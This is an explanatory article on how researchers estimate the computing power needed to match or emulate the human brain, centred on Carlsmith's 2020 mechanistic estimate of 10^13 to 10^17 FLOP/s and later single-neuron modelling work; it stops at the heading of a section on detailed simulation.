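# How much computing power brain-like AI needs: how the estimates are made and how uncertain they are

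## What is being estimated?

Scientists have tried to estimate the computing power of the human brain since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann published a figure. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used such estimates to forecast when computers would match human abilities. The estimates concern two practical questions: how fast a computer would have to be to do the mental work of a human brain, and how much computing it would take to produce a system that can do that work. Most published estimates of the speed fall between about 10^12 and 10^21 operations per second, a factor of a billion apart, and estimates for simulating the brain in molecular detail are far higher.

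Carlsmith (2020) gives the most thorough treatment of the speed question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He found that people often discuss the brain's computing power but rarely explain what they mean by it, so he devotes a good part of the study to defining what the number is supposed to measure.

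### Operations and orders of magnitude

Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, as significant digits multiplied by a power of a base, like 3.2 × 10^5 in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computing, like litres of water, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a rate, like litres per minute. The V100, a data-centre chip that Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000 at the time. At full speed, it would perform roughly 10^19 FLOP in a day. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

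An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Fugaku is between three and four orders of magnitude faster than one V100. Writers on this subject use orders of magnitude and plot their figures on a logarithmic scale because nearly every estimate is a product of several uncertain quantities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For example, if the brain has about 10^11 neurons and each has between 10^3 and 10^4 connections, adding the exponents (11 + 3 and 11 + 4) gives a total of between 10^14 and 10^15 connections. A tenfold error in either quantity changes the answer by one order of magnitude, whatever its size.

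Ordinary averages are also misleading when the estimates are so far apart. The arithmetic mean of 10^13 and 10^17 is about 5 × 10^16, and it would hardly change if the lower figure were a thousand times smaller. Averaging the exponents gives 10^15, which both figures influence equally. On this scale a factor of two is a small difference, because it changes the exponent by only about 0.3.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

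A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It receives most of them on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends its own along a single long fibre, the axon. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to where the axon meets other cells.

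Each such meeting place is a synapse. A spike that arrives there can cause the axon to release chemicals, which cross a very narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors open further channels, which shifts the neuron's voltage slightly towards or away from its threshold. Modellers usually summarise the expected size of this shift in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning. Most estimates of the brain's computing count synaptic events, where one event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

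Neurons also exchange slower chemical messages and pass current directly through electrical junctions, and the brain's non-neuronal cells take part in some signalling. Researchers are less certain how much these other channels contribute to mental work.

The usual figure for the number of neurons is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With four brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is roughly 73 to 99 billion (86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4). The one other whole-brain count he found, of five elderly women, used the same technique and gave a mean of 67 billion, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion. He concludes that nobody has established the number. This matters for neuroanatomy but hardly affects an estimate of computing power,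 since 99 billion is only 1.6 times 61 billion, about a fifth of an order of magnitude. Carlsmith rounds to 10^11.

*The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts about 16 billion of the brain's neurons, or 19 per cent, in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. However, the averages in the three studies it compares range from 10 to 21 billion. The cortex's share affects any estimate that scales up from measurements of a piece of cortex to the whole brain.

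Synapses are harder to count because only an electron microscope resolves them properly and they begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all, so any calculation that multiplies by the number of synapses has the same tenfold uncertainty. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, compared with about 300 for a single V100 GPU.

### Three meanings of neuromorphic AI

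The phrase "neuromorphic AI" covers three different undertakings, and the amount of computing required depends on which of them a speaker has in mind.

Engineers use "brain-like" for chips modeled on the brain's structure. In this neuromorphic hardware, the units typically exchange spikes, do little while no spike arrives, and sit beside the memory that holds their weights, whereas a conventional processor has to fetch weights from a separate memory. The main promise of neuromorphic chips is that they use less energy per operation. Whether they also need fewer operations is a separate question, and FLOP/s is an awkward measure for them because a spiking unit may not perform floating-point arithmetic.

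The phrase can also refer to algorithms borrowed from the brain, whatever hardware they run on. A familiar example is the artificial neural network, whose units add up weighted inputs, loosely as neurons do. It usually runs on ordinary graphics chips. Designers can keep the parts of an algorithm that help with a task and drop the rest, so the result may need much less computing than a faithful copy of the brain would.

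*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. It reserves the word "simulation" for a model that matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style very well but will probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The chosen level of detail matters because a model that tracks molecules needs vastly more computing power than one that tracks only spikes.

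These projects can be combined or pursued separately. An emulation can run on graphics chips, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe feasibility studies, run on large clusters of these chips, that approach the scale of the human brain with simplified biophysics. A neuromorphic chip can also run a network whose wiring doesn't resemble any part of a brain.

### Running a system and training it

The running requirement is the FLOP/s a finished system needs to work at about human speed. The training requirement is the total FLOP needed to produce the system. The two can be far apart. For ResNet-152, an old image classifier, Carlsmith cites about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and about 10^19 FLOP to train the network, a billion times more. Classifying ten images a second takes 10^11 FLOP/s, and a computer of exactly that speed would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to train the network.

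Training takes so much computation because it consists largely of running the system repeatedly and adjusting it. A system that needs more computing power to run therefore generally needs more computation to train. But the two requirements are measured in different units, and no fixed ratio converts one into the other.

An adult brain has already done most of its learning, so measurements of its signalling can help estimate the computing power needed to run something as capable, but they leave open how much computing would be needed to produce it. Forecasts in the style of Moravec and Kurzweil compared available computers with the running requirement, and critics objected that a fast computer does nothing useful without the right software. Both men knew this and made further arguments about software. In machine learning, training uses computing and data to produce software that nobody knows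 how to write by hand, so the objection can be restated as a question about how much computing training requires. Estimates of that amount often start from biological anchors, such as the computation in one human lifetime.

### Enough is not the same as the minimum

Carlsmith looks for a number F such that any cognitive task the human brain can perform can be performed with F FLOP/s. He defines a cognitive task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. The condition applies to one task at a time, so F need not be enough to match the best physicist and the best novelist at once. Because only inputs and outputs matter, a system could meet the standard without being conscious or being the same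 person as anyone. If a task also needs a body, only the brain's share of the work counts.

He uses an analogy to explain what the brain can and cannot show about F. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river that already has a bridge, and you wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the existing bridge is brick, you can count its bricks. If it has 100,000, then 100,000 is enough, but it may not be necessary, because a cleverer design might use far fewer. To find the minimum, you would need a theory of how few bricks a bridge can have. If the existing bridge is steel, you first have to work out how many bricks do the job of that much steel, and the result is still only a sufficient number.

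If a model running at N FLOP/s would reproduce everything in the brain that matters to its performance, then the minimum computing power needed to match that performance is at most N FLOP/s. The minimum could be well below N, because the brain was shaped by constraints that engineers do not share. It had to grow from a genome of limited size, run on the energy the body could supply, fit inside a skull, and evolve from earlier structures. So computers that fall short of a brain-based estimate might still be fast enough to match the brain. Exceeding the estimate also does not mean that a machine of human ability is about to appear, since someone still has to create the software.

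Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, thought that for some tasks, a good estimate of how much computing power is enough might also be close to the minimum needed. He expected that the brain performs at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

### Four senses of "equivalent to the brain"

Much of the literature refers to computing power "equivalent" to the brain's. The bridge analogy also illustrates the problem with this term. Bricks can make a bridge, but the number equivalent to a steel bridge depends on what the comparison is for. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "equivalent" into four groups and finds none of them fully satisfactory.

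The simplest option is to estimate the computing power required for task performance by any method. This is closest to what a forecaster cares about, and it avoids arguments over how much a machine must resemble a brain. Its weakness is that the true requirement depends on how efficient an algorithm can be in theory, which neither brains nor existing AI systems reveal directly.

One can narrow the question by requiring the system to work in a brain-like way, which makes evidence from neuroscience much more directly relevant. But it is hard to say how brain-like the system must be. A program might divide its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, but use methods within each hemisphere that no brain uses. If that program qualifies, the answer again depends on the limits of efficiency. If it does not, the definition needs a stricter threshold, and Carlsmith found no principled way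 to set one. Requiring "the brain's own algorithm" does not help much, because a physical system can be described at many levels. Carlsmith considers the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, playing the video game Donkey Kong. To play the game "the way the chip does it", a copy might have to reproduce each transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall layout of the processor, and each choice requires a different amount of computation. He also proposes that any definition, when applied to an ordinary computer, should give the FLOP/s that the computer actually performs. A definition that demands the lowest level of detail fails this check, because simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the V100 performs.

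Another restriction, findability, limits the estimate to systems that a particular process could produce, such as a training procedure like those used today or a search resembling evolution. Among measures of this kind, Carlsmith prefers the computing power that the first human-built systems to do the job will actually use, because it is the most relevant to when such systems will arrive. This is difficult to estimate because it depends on what future research will discover, and neuroscience provides little evidence about that.

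The remaining group consists of analogies with computers, such as "the number of operations the brain performs per second". This number depends on what an analyst chooses to treat as a basic operation, since the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it delivers spikes to synapses. Carlsmith sees more promise in a variant that counts the FLOP/s required for the most demanding useful task a perfectly skilled programmer could make the machine do. For a V100, this gives the correct answer, 10^14. Applying it to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. Teaching a person through talk and reading seems to qualify, while rebuilding the tissue into a different device does not, and the boundary between them is unclear.

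Carlsmith's main estimates of computing power are for performing tasks by any method. His detailed probabilities, however, apply only to a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role of its counterpart in the brain. He thinks it very plausible that such a model is more elaborate than the tasks require.

### What the estimates take for granted

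Every such estimate assumes that the right software exists and that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can in principle perform the tasks. Most scientists accept the second assumption, though a few philosophers and physicists dispute it. The estimates do not assume that the brain itself does anything like floating-point arithmetic.

Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and enough bandwidth for moving data, to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. He excludes absurdly large amounts, because a machine that stored an answer to every possible input would need almost no arithmetic. Assuming sufficient memory and bandwidth is a heavy idealisation. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, its synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time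 step. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing speed does. A computer with the required FLOP/s may therefore still be unable to run the system, and the estimates do not show which actual machines could.

### Who uses the numbers, and how they arrive at them

People use these estimates mainly to forecast AI timelines, the dates by which AI systems might perform various human tasks. Open Philanthropy commissioned its work for this purpose, to guide grants on the risks of advanced AI. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis to study when training various systems would become affordable. Some models of automation also take the computing needed to do human work as an input. People planning brain emulation research need to know what hardware a given level of detail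 would require.

For the running requirement, Carlsmith distinguishes four methods:

- The mechanistic method, to which he gives the most weight and which leads him to a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, estimates the computing needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does.
- The functional method starts from a machine that already does the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales its computing up to the whole.
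- The limit method combines the brain's energy use with the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, to arrive at a ceiling.
- The communication method infers computing power from the rate at which signals travel between the brain's parts, by comparison with computers for which both quantities are available.

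## How much computing would it take to reproduce the brain's signalling?

A great deal of chemistry goes on inside a neuron, but a process in there can affect how well a person performs a task only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the chemistry and still do the neuron's share of the work. The mechanistic method rests on this idea, which Carlsmith took from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He adds up the computing under three heads:

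total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard neuron signalling has two parts, synaptic transmission and firing decisions. Synaptic transmission is the effect of an arriving spike on the receiving neuron, and firing decisions are the steps by which a neuron's inputs lead it to spike or stay silent. Learning covers the changes experience makes to both. Other signalling covers everything else, from slow chemical messengers to direct electrical contacts between cells.

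### How often spikes arrive

The computing power needed to reproduce synaptic transmission is the number of synaptic events per second multiplied by the FLOP required per event. The number of events per second is the number of synapses, 10^14 to 10^15, multiplied by the average firing rate of neurons.

Recordings from living animals usually show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times per second, although some human cortical neurons can fire more than 300 times per second in a slice of tissue. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10 spikes per second. He uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because the brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. Each spike lets charged particles through the neuron's membrane, and pumping them back takes energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per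 second. Even with parameters that all tended to understate the energy each spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

Recordings probably overstate the average, because an electrode picks up a neuron only when it fires and researchers easily miss the quiet ones. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. With these rates, the calculation is:

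(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second

If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the upper figure would rise to 10^16, and everything computed from it would also be ten times higher. Lennie's estimate would have to be too low by one or two orders of magnitude. Older estimates often assumed even higher rates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse in 1998, and Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second a year later, which is largely why their totals are high.

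Multiplying the upper figures for synapses per neuron and firing rate may give too high an estimate. Synapses also use energy, so a brain with 10,000 of them per neuron might not have enough energy for the higher firing rates. Carlsmith raises this possibility but does not work out which combinations the energy supply would allow.

### What one event costs

The lowest plausible estimate is one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse. A program can reproduce the spike's effect by adding the synaptic weight to a running total of the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either occurs or doesn't. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection because they multiply each input by its weight before adding, but their inputs correspond to firing rates, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey.

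This addition does not have to be very precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. The neuroscientist Christof Koch put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits, and some theorists think certain synapses have only two strengths. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, so the operations he counts are less precise than those manufacturers traditionally use to rate supercomputers, and a chip can usually perform more of them per second.

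The strongest case for a higher price comes from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. A spike does not shift the voltage all at once. It opens channels that let current in and then close again over some 20 milliseconds, so the effect of each spike has a shape in time. Whether two inputs add up to a new spike can depend on how these shapes overlap. Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP per event for computing the shape, one for multiplying by the weight and at least 10 for learning. He combines this with 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and 5 spikes per second:

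2.4 × 10^14 × 5 × about 50 FLOP = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Sarpeshkar presents the result as a lower bound, but it depends as much on his firing rate as on his filter. At Lennie's generous estimate of 0.94 spikes per second, the same calculation gives about 10^16. Carlsmith is not sure what operations Sarpeshkar has in mind. He finds it plausible that the time course matters, although two of his experts thought a model could summarise it with little computation or leave it out.

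Synapses are unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any transmitter ranges from less than one in ten at some synapses to more than nine in ten at others. Drawing a random number from a simple distribution would reproduce this and take only a few extra operations. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

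Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per event. Sarpeshkar's figure accounts for 40 of these, and the other 60 are a safety margin for anything Carlsmith may have missed, with no particular mechanism behind them. Synaptic transmission then requires between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Counting events or counting milliseconds

All of this assumes that a synapse costs nothing while no spike arrives. Many simulations work differently. They divide time into steps and update every synapse at every step, whether or not anything has happened there. With steps of one millisecond, the count becomes:

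(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × 1,000 steps per second = 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second

Even at one FLOP per update, this equals or exceeds the top of the event-based range. The two counts differ so much because a synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gets no spike in at least 999 of every 1,000 steps.

Skipping the idle steps seems legitimate as long as nothing unpredictable happens during them. If a current only decays, a program can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate how far it has decayed. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues ran a large cortical simulation that worked partly this way, updating its neurons at every step but its synapses only when they received a spike. Ordinary neural network software still wastes a lot of computation multiplying by zero, but Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, not something the brain's tasks require. The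 shortcut would fail if synapses kept processing information between spikes in ways that no formula could sum up afterwards, a possibility that is most serious for learning.

### When a neuron fires

Firing decisions may add substantially to the computing needed, even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. A simulation may have to check many times a second whether each neuron has reached its threshold. At 1,000 checks per second and no more than one spike per second, the extra checks make up for the smaller number of neurons. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, expected firing decisions to add almost nothing because there are so many fewer neurons than synapses.

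The computing required then depends on how detailed the model of each neuron has to be. The simplest candidate is the unit used in most artificial neural networks, which outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. One such operation every 10 milliseconds comes to 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Izhikevich's model describes a neuron with two equations and takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the flow of different charged particles through the neuron's membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. These operation counts come from Izhikevich, and Carlsmith did not verify them.

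He takes 10^13 and 10^17 as his low and high figures, but both are debatable. Some simulations of very simple neurons need time steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond for the whole network to behave correctly, which would greatly increase the computing required. On the other hand, Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculate at once when the neuron would have fired.

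Simple models predict real neurons fairly well under some conditions. In a 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner, such models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do with their inputs. No one knows how good a prediction has to be, either. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the exact timing of spikes matters or only their rate, and in most of the brain they don't know what a given neuron does, so they can't check whether a model does the same job. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

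Several experts thought a neuron's task had to be simple because so little information goes in and out, but a short input can require a lot of computing. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out far fewer. Factoring one particular number about 800 bits long took the equivalent of roughly 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons presumably do nothing like this, but the experts' argument needs a further premise to limit how much computing neurons do.

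### What dendrites add

Dendrites can do more than carry inputs to the cell body, which is all they do in the simple models. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch may have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and branches can generate spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked 5 to 10 times as often as cell bodies.

An argument from Amodei suggests that including nonlinear operations in the dendrites adds little computation. An operation is nonlinear if its output is not proportional to its input. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each nonlinear operation takes 10. If the only nonlinear operation is in the cell body, one pass takes 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead grouped into 10 branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, and the cell body combines the results, one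 pass takes 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branching points than inputs, so the computation can increase by at most a factor of about 11.

However, this comparison counts computation for every input at every step, whereas the event-based estimate counts it only for spikes. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second gets about one event per millisecond, which takes one FLOP. If it also has 100 branches whose nonlinear operations need recomputing every millisecond, they add 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. Over 10^11 neurons, the total is about 10^17 FLOP/s, so even this fairly elaborate neuron stays within Carlsmith's range, at the top. A thousand branches per neuron would raise the total to 10^18 FLOP/s.

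### One cortical neuron as a deep network

The best-known evidence for much higher computing requirements comes from a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in *Neuron* in 2021. They started from a detailed simulation of one large pyramidal cell in layer 5 of the cortex, fed random spikes into its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its response millisecond by millisecond. The successful network had seven layers with 128 channels each and about 10 million parameters, and it accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

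For spikes, the network scored 0.9911 on a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). This means that, given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network assigns the higher spike probability to the first about 99 per cent of the time. The score is less impressive than it sounds because a neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so false alarms in just 1 per cent of those would produce about ten false spikes for every real one.

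The network had to be large because of the currents that flow through NMDA receptors, whose channels respond to voltage as well as to neurotransmitter. When the researchers removed these currents, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the large network's first layer takes about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond and the other six layers together take about 3.4 million, which he rounds to 10 million in total. Each step is two FLOP, so one neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s and 10^11 neurons need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times his high figure. Beniaguev's team described the network's size as an upper bound. They thought a smaller network might be enough and published their data so that others could look for one.

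Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a smaller network that also models the cell well. They suspected that the earlier network was large because its design suited the problem badly. It had no memory, so it had to work out the cell's state afresh from a long stretch of past input. Their model keeps a small set of memory values, each of which fades at its own learned speed. A small network updates these values at each step from the synaptic inputs and the previous memory. The model passed the earlier study's threshold for a good fit, an AUC of 0.991, with about 53,000 parameters. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs as a branch of a dendrite might, needed only about 8,100.

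Spieler and colleagues compare the models by parameters, but one can make a rough conversion. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, as in Carlsmith's sum for the large network, the whole-brain figures are as follows:

| Model of the same simulated neuron | Parameters | Implied FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | about 10 million | 2 × 10^21 |
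| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 10^19 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,100 | 2 × 10^18 |

Better network design thus cut the estimate for the same neuron by about three orders of magnitude, so most of the original figure came from the kind of network used. The smallest entry is still some 20 times higher than Carlsmith's high figure for firing decisions, so even the later work implies that a single neuron needs more computing than the simple models do.

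Applying these estimates to every neuron in the brain probably overstates the computing required. Large pyramidal cells are among the most elaborate neurons, while about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses. If only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons had to be modelled with branches, the total would be about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the Hodgkin–Huxley figure.

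Every attempt to simplify the neuron left some of its complexity in place. Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory values for an accurate fit, far more than ordinary simplified models have, and performance fell sharply when they made the combination of inputs less nonlinear. The 8,100-parameter version also relies on information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and it performed worse when they scrambled that information. They acknowledge that how large a model has to be depends on what counts as a good enough fit. The target in both studies was also itself a simulation, and it is uncertain how closely that simulation matches a living cell.

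Predicting a neuron's behaviour may also take more computing than matching what the neuron contributes. Predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's team proposed testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. A single simulated leaky memory neuron can learn surprisingly hard tasks. It judged with 77 per cent accuracy whether a path connected two dots in an image that it received one pixel at a time. But for such tasks Spieler and colleagues used much larger versions, with 150 memory values, and trained them by a method that few think biology could use. They warn against drawing conclusions about real neurons from these results.

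Carlsmith wrote before this work and treated the seven-layer network as suggestive but weak evidence. He kept 10^17 as his high figure for firing decisions, partly because he believed many computational neuroscientists would think even a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron is more than the brain's tasks require.

### Learning

So far, we have assumed that the weights are fixed. In a real brain, they change with experience, neurons become more or less excitable, and new synapses form. Learning new things is one of the tasks a brain can perform, so the running requirement has to include the computing needed for these changes in an adult brain.

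Some of the changes are so rare that they would add little to the computation needed. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. If 5 per cent of 10^15 human synapses were replaced every two weeks, about 4 × 10^7 would change each second. Even at 10,000 FLOP per change, this would require 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, well below the bottom of the range. Other changes require the cell to build new proteins or switch on genes, which takes minutes.

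A model may need to monitor a synapse constantly even if the synapse's strength rarely changes. In one well-studied form of learning, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on whether the neuron on one side fires a few milliseconds before or after the neuron on the other, so a model has to keep track of recent firing times at every synapse. Short-term changes in strength, which last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, are quick and frequent.

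Known learning rules give some idea of the price:

- Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity on its two sides, cost perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
- Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, roughly doubles the cost of running a network, because each pass forward needs a pass backward of similar size.
- A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not wipe out old ones. Carlsmith guesses that it multiplies the cost by between 2 and 30.
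- Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error, would cost vastly more, but he found nobody who thought the brain used them.

Energy use gives a rough check on how much computing learning would add. Lennie attributed about 54 per cent of the cortex's energy to keeping neurons ready to fire, to firing, and to restoring them afterwards. Less than half remains for learning and everything else, so if computing were proportional to energy, including learning would less than double the total. It may not be proportional, because some processes that use almost no energy take a great deal of computing to simulate.

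For learning, Carlsmith allows between less than 1 and 100 FLOP per synaptic event, or at most 10^17 FLOP/s. He counts this allowance among his largest uncertainties. If learning required updating every synapse every millisecond, each FLOP per update would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are considerably more channels than synapses. Neuroscientists have no agreed theory of how the brain learns, so the amount of computing that learning needs remains unsettled.

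### Glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions

The remaining term covers mechanisms that clearly exist and in several cases clearly matter. They affect the budget only if they would add much to a total that already reaches 10^17. Carlsmith thinks they would not, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes.

Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons, fit this description best. Many drift through the fluid between cells and take effect over seconds or minutes. Some are small proteins that a neuron releases only after several hundred spikes. A cell that releases the hormone oxytocin, for example, sends out about one packet every few seconds. A program can represent a message to a large group of neurons by changing one number that they share.

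Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are a harder case. Some of them, the astrocytes, wrap around synapses and can respond to a neuron's activity within about 120 milliseconds. In zebrafish, astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then make it change its behaviour. The brain has close to one glial cell per neuron, according to better counts than those behind the old textbook figure of ten. If a glial cell took as much computing to model as a neuron, including glia would at most double the part of the estimate that scales with the number of cells. A non-neuronal cell also uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which would be odd if glia did most of the brain's information processing. However, an astrocyte might take more computing to model than a neuron, because one human astrocyte may touch around two million synapses.

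The argument from slowness does not apply to gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between neurons, which pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, continuously and in both directions. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, said that a gap junction can be treated as a synapse that updates at every time step. At 1,000 steps per second, one junction would need as much computing as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. Gap junctions would therefore have to be at least 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to need no more computing in total. Neuroscientists consider them much less common, but Carlsmith gives no count and relies mainly on his impression that experts regard their role as minor.

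The general argument that slow processes need little computing also has critics. Adam Marblestone, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, pointed out that there could be so many slow processes, with so many interacting parts, that they add up to a lot of computing. Eve Marder, who studies small nerve circuits, said that the usual division between fast and slow processes partly reflects what experimenters can measure and what modellers have the computing power to simulate. In the animal, the two interact constantly. If a model had to update the slow variables as often as the fast ones to capture this interaction, their slowness would not reduce the computing required.

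### The total, and which way it may be wrong

Carlsmith estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission, the same for firing decisions, and at most 10^17 for learning. The upper figures add up to 3 × 10^17, but he considers a factor of three meaningless at this level of precision and keeps 10^13 to 10^17 for all three together.

He began with one FLOP per synaptic event, added a hundredfold margin, and then observed that various models of neurons and of learning would fit within it, so the agreement between the parts is not independent confirmation. The range describes the models he finds plausible and is not a confidence interval.

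The estimate is too low if the event-based shortcut fails. Some neurons also work with much finer timing than a millisecond. Owls locate sounds with neurons that respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds. Updating every synapse in the human brain that often would take 10^19 to 10^20 operations per second, although such precision may be confined to a few circuits. Dendrites, the molecular machinery inside synapses, and firing rates near 10 per second could each raise the total. These possibilities are not independent. If synapses turn out to perform elaborate computations that no one can simplify, dendrites probably do too. Calculating how much a model grows when it follows the biology in finer detail is a separate task.

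An estimate based on reproducing the brain's signalling is too high if the brain's units of computation are larger than single neurons. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that their joint activity varies along only about ten dimensions. Many cells may carry the same signal, perhaps because single cells are unreliable, and a computer without that noise would not need the copies. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Very different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties give almost the same rhythm, so a program could produce it without matching any particular combination. However, Marder cautions that most models of this circuit fail to reproduce its smooth changes from one rhythm to another.

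Someone who counts synapses without knowing how the brain uses them may greatly overestimate the computing needed. Engineers who did not understand the V100 chip would make the same mistake if they applied the mechanistic method to it, counting one FLOP for each transistor at each tick of its clock. With 2 × 10^10 transistors and about 10^9 ticks per second, they would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do.

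Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, but acknowledges that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. Nobody has yet confirmed on a whole animal that modelling the signals is enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

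## How much more does a detailed simulation of the brain need?

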